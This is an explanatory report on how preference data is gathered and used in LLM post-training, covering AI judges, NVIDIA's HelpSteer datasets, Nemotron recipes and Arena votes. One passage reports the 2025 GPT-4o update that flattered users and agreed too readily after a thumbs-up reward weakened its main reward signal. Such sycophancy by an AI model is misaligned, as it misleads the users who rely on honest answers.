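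Agreement on averages can hide large errors. Cui and colleagues had people and GPT-4 judge their chatbot against rivals on the same 266 pairs. GPT-4 gave it an average win rate of 67.3%, close to the 64.3% people gave it. But on one set of prompts GPT-4 put the win rate at 61.0% and people put it at 46.3%, while on another GPT-4's figure was 11 points lower than people's. The samples were small, but when an expert worked out the right answers to the reasoning questions, the result closely matched people's verdict. Claude 3, a judge from another company, was further from people's average than GPT-4, at 76.1%.

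Tests with fixed answers don't need a judge, but they don't measure tone, tact or clarity, which are the main reasons to collect preferences. If models trained on GPT-4o's careful ratings score no better on a benchmark suite than models trained with the size rule, which always prefers the bigger model's answer, the suite may also miss the benefit of careful human labels. Equal scores are therefore good evidence that AI labels teach general competence, but weak evidence that they produce a chatbot people like as much as one trained on human labels.

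### Judges from closed labs

UltraFeedback, Tülu 3 and half of Olmo 3's preference data relied on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict using their models' outputs to build competitors. A commercial developer that trains on GPT-4o's ratings therefore takes a legal risk, and depends on a rival that can raise prices or cut off access. If only closed models were good judges, control of those judges would replace human preference data as the labs' moat.

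Open-weight judges seem to have been good enough to label preference data since 2024. Tülu 3 had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and ran DPO on each set of labels.

| Judge | Weights | Average score after DPO |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Closed | 57.3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | Open | 57.2 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Closed | 57.0 |
| GPT-4o mini | Closed | 56.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Open | 56.6 |

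A gap of 0.1 points is negligible, because changing only the random seed in the imitation stage moved the 8B model's average by up to 0.3 points. The team chose GPT-4o partly because it was convenient and cheap to run. Much stronger open-weight models have appeared since, and the size rule doesn't use a judge.

This comparison used the same kind of benchmarks, so it could have missed differences in taste or in the handling of hard cases. A developer can check an open judge more directly by paying people to label a sample of its own comparisons. At Lambert's prices, 2,000 labels would cost from $2,000 to a little over $20,000. The labels could also help correct the judge, since the 2026 statistical review describes methods for combining plentiful, biased AI labels with a small amount of good human data.

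## Open human labels and the feedback that stays private

A small amount of good human data helps open developers only if someone pays for it and publishes it. The chipmaker NVIDIA has done both since 2023 with its HelpSteer datasets, which are the clearest public evidence of what careful human labels add to a model.

### The HelpSteer datasets

NVIDIA began with *HelpSteer* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2023), in which annotators rated answers one at a time, scoring each from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Scale AI supplied the annotators, who first took a training course that ended with a test on 35 sample answers. NVIDIA avoided GPT-4 labels partly because of OpenAI's terms of use. It released the data under CC-BY-4.0, which allows commercial use with credit to the source, and kept that licence for the later sets.

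When NVIDIA later used the first set to train a Llama 3 70B reward model, the model scored only 66.1% on RewardBench, which tests how often a reward model picks the better of two answers. The first set had one annotator per answer. For *HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024), NVIDIA used at least three and added two more when they disagreed strongly. It also clarified its guidelines as unclear cases came up, and NVIDIA and Scale AI together threw out about half of all annotations. Annotators' agreement about helpfulness, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, rose from 0.465 to 0.791.

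The same Llama 3 model scored 88.8% when trained on HelpSteer2's 10,681 pairs of answers and 73.9% when trained on Anthropic's much larger helpfulness and harmlessness data, so volume mattered less than careful labelling and answers from newer models. NVIDIA's 340B model reached 92.0% with HelpSteer2, compared with 84.7% for GPT-4o.

A reward model trained on AI labels was not far behind. ArmoRM, which has only 8 billion parameters and learned from GPT-4's data, scored 90.8% overall. But on the hard chat questions, which often ask for the better of two good answers, it scored 76.8%, against 80.3% and 87.1% for the two HelpSteer2 models. The later HelpSteer3-Preference paper points out that GPT-4 had decided some of the correct answers in that part of the test, which should have favoured ArmoRM.

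In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) released direct comparisons of the same answers, with written reasons. Their best reward model was trained on both these comparisons and the earlier ratings. It scored 94.1% and ranked first among more than 140 models in October 2024. A model trained on the helpfulness ratings alone scored 93.0%, so the comparisons added about one point.

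NVIDIA's filtering may also remove useful data. Agreement on the raw comparisons was only 0.489, and it rose to 0.878 after the researchers dropped outlying judgements, pairs with wide disagreement, and ties. They treat wide disagreement as a sign that annotators missed something or that the task was too subjective, so the cleaned data probably contains too few questions of taste.

*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) extended the series to specialist work. Scale AI supplied annotators who had science degrees or software engineering experience, and a second vendor, Translated, supplied fluent speakers of 13 languages. The annotators compared answers from 17 models and could search the web but not use AI tools. General requests make up 46% of the comparisons, code 22%, languages other than English 20%, and science and mathematics 12%.

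Leading reward models had passed 95% on RewardBench by then, so NVIDIA switched to two harder tests, RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Its best conventional reward models scored 82.4% and 73.7%, about ten points above the best earlier results. The new labels explain only part of this gain:

| Comparisons used to train Llama 3.3 70B | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 77.3 | 68.6 |
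| All of HelpSteer3-Preference | 78.5 | 68.9 |
| Languages other than English only | 82.4 | 69.4 |
| English only (general, science and code) | 79.9 | 73.7 |

The two top scores came from different models, each using part of the data. Combining all the data gave more than four times as many comparisons, but added about one point on one test and almost nothing on the other. But both tests mostly require the reward model to spot mistakes, so they could miss improvements in taste.

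NVIDIA asked the annotators comparing code to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness. A reward model trained only on their comparisons scored 54.8% on JudgeBench's coding questions, barely better than chance. Wang and colleagues suggest that this is because the test measures only correctness. Developers can check correctness automatically, but readability is largely a matter of judgement, which human annotators can supply.

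NVIDIA also used the English reward model for RLHF on Llama 3.3 70B. The chatbot's score on Arena Hard, which uses an AI to judge answers to difficult user prompts, rose from 62.4 to 87.0, above GPT-4o's 79.3. The older HelpSteer2-Preference reward model had raised it to 80.7. Some of the gain may reflect a bias toward longer answers. When the wrong answer was the longer one, the English reward model's accuracy fell from 84.6% to 59.8%. The reward model trained on other languages was much less biased toward longer answers, but it raised the Arena Hard score only to 69.8.

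### Stretching a small human dataset

According to the *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024), NVIDIA used only about 20,000 human-annotated items to post-train the model. Half were for the imitation stage, and the other half made up the HelpSteer2 dataset. Models generated more than 98% of the post-training data.

NVIDIA first trained a reward model on HelpSteer2. It then gathered prompts, some synthetic and some from real users, and had several intermediate models answer each one. If a prompt had a known answer or an instruction that a program could check, NVIDIA used that check to choose the preferred answer. For most other prompts, it used the reward model. NVIDIA ran DPO on 160,000 of the resulting pairs, then three rounds of a related method on 300,000 pairs. The related method also accounts for the gap between the reward model's two scores.

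The three rounds raised Nemotron's score on MT-Bench, the chat test, from 7.90 to 8.22. The share of prompts on which it followed every instruction rose from 61.7% to 79.9%. But programs can check those instructions, so human labels may have contributed little to that gain.

NVIDIA used a language model as the judge in early rounds. It switched to the reward model because that was right on 87% of RewardBench's hard chat questions, against 54% for the language model. The language model was a weak judge, since versions of GPT-4 scored 70% to 75%. The pairs that the reward model ranked count as synthetic, even though it was trained on human ratings. The 98% figure therefore understates how much the final model depended on human judgment.

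NVIDIA's later models follow the same pattern on a larger scale. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) lists more than 7 million examples for the imitation stage, many with answers generated by other developers' open-weight models, such as DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-OSS-120B. People often supplied only the starting material. For example, NVIDIA took 565 questions by finance experts and used templates and models to turn them into 366,243 questions and answers about company filings, about 650 for each original question.

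The human preference data is separate and much smaller. It combines HelpSteer3 and some newer human comparisons with part of a public set of 140,000 votes from Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) and *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026) list the same two public sources, HelpSteer3 and the Arena votes, along with synthetic safety data.

### How much human preference data is public?

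| Dataset | Size after filtering | Annotators | Judgements collected per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer | 37,120 rated answers | About 200, in the US | 1 |
| HelpSteer2 | 10,681 pairs of rated answers | About 1,000, in the US | 3–5 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | 7,118 comparisons | As for HelpSteer2 | 3–5 |
| HelpSteer3-Preference | 40,476 comparisons | More than 6,400, in 77 countries and regions | 3–5 |

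HelpSteer3-Preference is less than 3% of the size of Meta's Llama 2 collection and about a sixth of the size of Meta's last weekly batch. The gap is smaller in individual judgements, because several people judged each HelpSteer3-Preference pair. Its 120,000 to 200,000 judgements would cost $0.7–1.1 million at the $5.60 that Meta probably paid per comparison, though specialists probably cost more.

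Small datasets can still help produce strong models, however. NVIDIA used HelpSteer2 and 100,000 mostly synthetic conversations to train several versions of Llama 3 70B. On each of NVIDIA's tests, at least one version roughly matched or beat Meta's own chat version, which Meta had trained with 10 million examples, though no single version did so on every test.

Lambert writes in his book that, as of 2026, no open model has fully open human preference data released with its collection methods. In his 2026 lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, he says that "very few" do and calls HelpSteer the best example. The lecture is more accurate, because NVIDIA published HelpSteer2 with its annotation guidelines and filtering rules, and HelpSteer2 was the only human preference data it reported using for Nemotron-4 340B. Nemotron 3 Super is less open, since its paper describes the newer comparisons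 only as "more recently collected human preference data".

In February 2024, Lambert predicted in Interconnects that much "generic alignment data" would eventually be open and reusable, while the need for expert data would remain. The first half has partly come true. Two other public datasets, Skywork-Preference and INF-ORM-Preference, incorporate HelpSteer2. NVIDIA also trained reward models for its 2025 and 2026 chatbots on HelpSteer3's comparisons of answers from models that were popular in August 2024. A reward model can evidently still learn general standards from old labels, even if they are a poor guide to a new chatbot's particular faults. But the supply of carefully documented data is small and depends heavily on NVIDIA, which has felt the need to collect more.

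Demand for experts has also lasted. Wang and colleagues noted in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring specialists despite having the strongest models, and took this as evidence that specialist labels are valuable. However, some of those specialists probably write tasks instead of comparing answers. Some expert preferences are also public, including nearly 14,000 HelpSteer3 comparisons in science and code.

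### Votes and ratings from users

Feedback from a product's own users is harder for rivals to obtain. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and Lambert says the companies that make them train their models on the user's choices.

Users' questions are valuable too. When NVIDIA compared prompts for Nemotron-4 340B, answers to real users' prompts scored lower on helpfulness than answers to its synthetic prompts, which suggests that the real prompts were harder. Some real prompts are public, including those in WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that HelpSteer3 drew on. But WildChat ends in April 2024, while the owner of a popular chatbot receives new prompts every day.

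Arena offers a way to estimate what such access is worth. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) found that OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic together accounted for 62.8% of the site's data, 68 times the combined share of leading academic and non-profit labs such as Ai2 and Stanford. Singh and colleagues attribute the gap to private tests of unreleased models, differences in how often the site showed each model, and the unannounced retirement of some models.

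They then trained models on a fixed budget with different proportions of Arena data. A moderate amount raised scores on ArenaHard by an estimated 112% but helped little on other tasks. ArenaHard's prompts come from Arena, so the models may mostly have learned what Arena's visitors ask and like. The Arena data replaced other instruction data, so it is also unclear how much of the gain came from the votes and how much from the prompts and answers.

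Arena's operators replied that the paper contained errors. They said any developer could submit models, and that one company's decision to test more was not unfair to others. This reasonably answers the charge of favouritism, but a company that tests more models still gets more data. Rivals can now buy some of the same feedback. Lambert reports that Arena reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within about eight months of launching a paid service that tests companies' models against each other.

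User feedback can also make a model worse. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that it had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI released it because its standard tests looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like it.

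OpenAI blamed the ratings only in part, and it had more of them than almost any rival. The episode suggests that ratings are valuable mainly to a developer that can tell when users are rewarding the wrong thing. Hired annotators can favour flattery too, but a lab can give them guidelines and check their work.

### What newer recipes leave to preferences

Exclusive feedback is worth less if training depends less on it. Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* (2026) traces how post-training recipes have changed. In 2022, OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human-written answers and then with a reward model that learned from human comparisons. In January 2025, DeepSeek-R1 made reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers the main stage. By mid-2026, DeepSeek and NVIDIA were each training ten or more specialist models and distilling them into one.

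Lambert guesses that developers still use some human preference data but rely much more on synthetic data. He adds that reward models are no longer the main target of reinforcement learning. Lambert and Timbers can only compare the recipes that developers publish, mostly for open-weight models, so closed labs may rely on human preferences more than those recipes suggest.

Nemotron 3 Super is one example of how reinforcement learning can be divided into stages. The first stage uses 21 training environments, covering areas such as mathematics, code, safety and chat. In the second, the model tries to fix real software problems, and automatic tests check whether each attempt succeeds. RLHF comes last, to improve instruction-following, robustness and general conversation quality, although NVIDIA also uses the preference-based reward model in the first stage.

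This reward model started as Qwen3-235B, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It follows written principles on subjects such as safety and the chatbot's identity. Human comparisons therefore refine a model that was already quite capable, which may be why a fairly small public set of them is useful.

Timbers says the RLHF stage brought "pretty massive gains", and suspects that other developers dropped RLHF partly because it went out of fashion. Even so, Nemotron 3 Super scored 73.9 on the second version of Arena Hard, while OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B scored 90.3. The two were much closer on many reasoning tests. OpenAI's private preference data could explain the difference, but so could its other training methods, and one chat benchmark is weak evidence.

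Preference training can also undo gains from other training. Nemotron-Cascade 2's developers tried RLHF with and without the model reasoning before it answered. Training in both modes slightly improved results on some benchmarks but damaged instruction-following, and they could not fully recover what the model had gained from verifiable rewards. They therefore used RLHF only with reasoning turned on and gave a bonus to good answers that were also concise.

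Rubrics, which are checklists for good answers, have taken over some of the work between automatic checks and human preferences. *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) gives the reward formula for tasks in which the model uses software tools. The reward is normally c, the share of required criteria that the model meets, minus a penalty for prohibited content. If the model causes a side effect that nobody requested, the reward becomes 0.25c − 0.25, so a model that meets every requirement earns 0 instead of 1, and one that meets half of them earns −0.125. Once experts have built such a task, each new model can practise on it without a new round of human comparisons.

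Criteria are harder to write for tone, character or an engaging story. When Wang and colleagues used the English reward model for RLHF, scores on WildBench, a test based on real user requests, rose by 9.5 points for creative tasks and only 4.3 for data analysis and mathematics. But coding scores rose the most, by 10.3 points, so preferences can also help where automatic checks are available.
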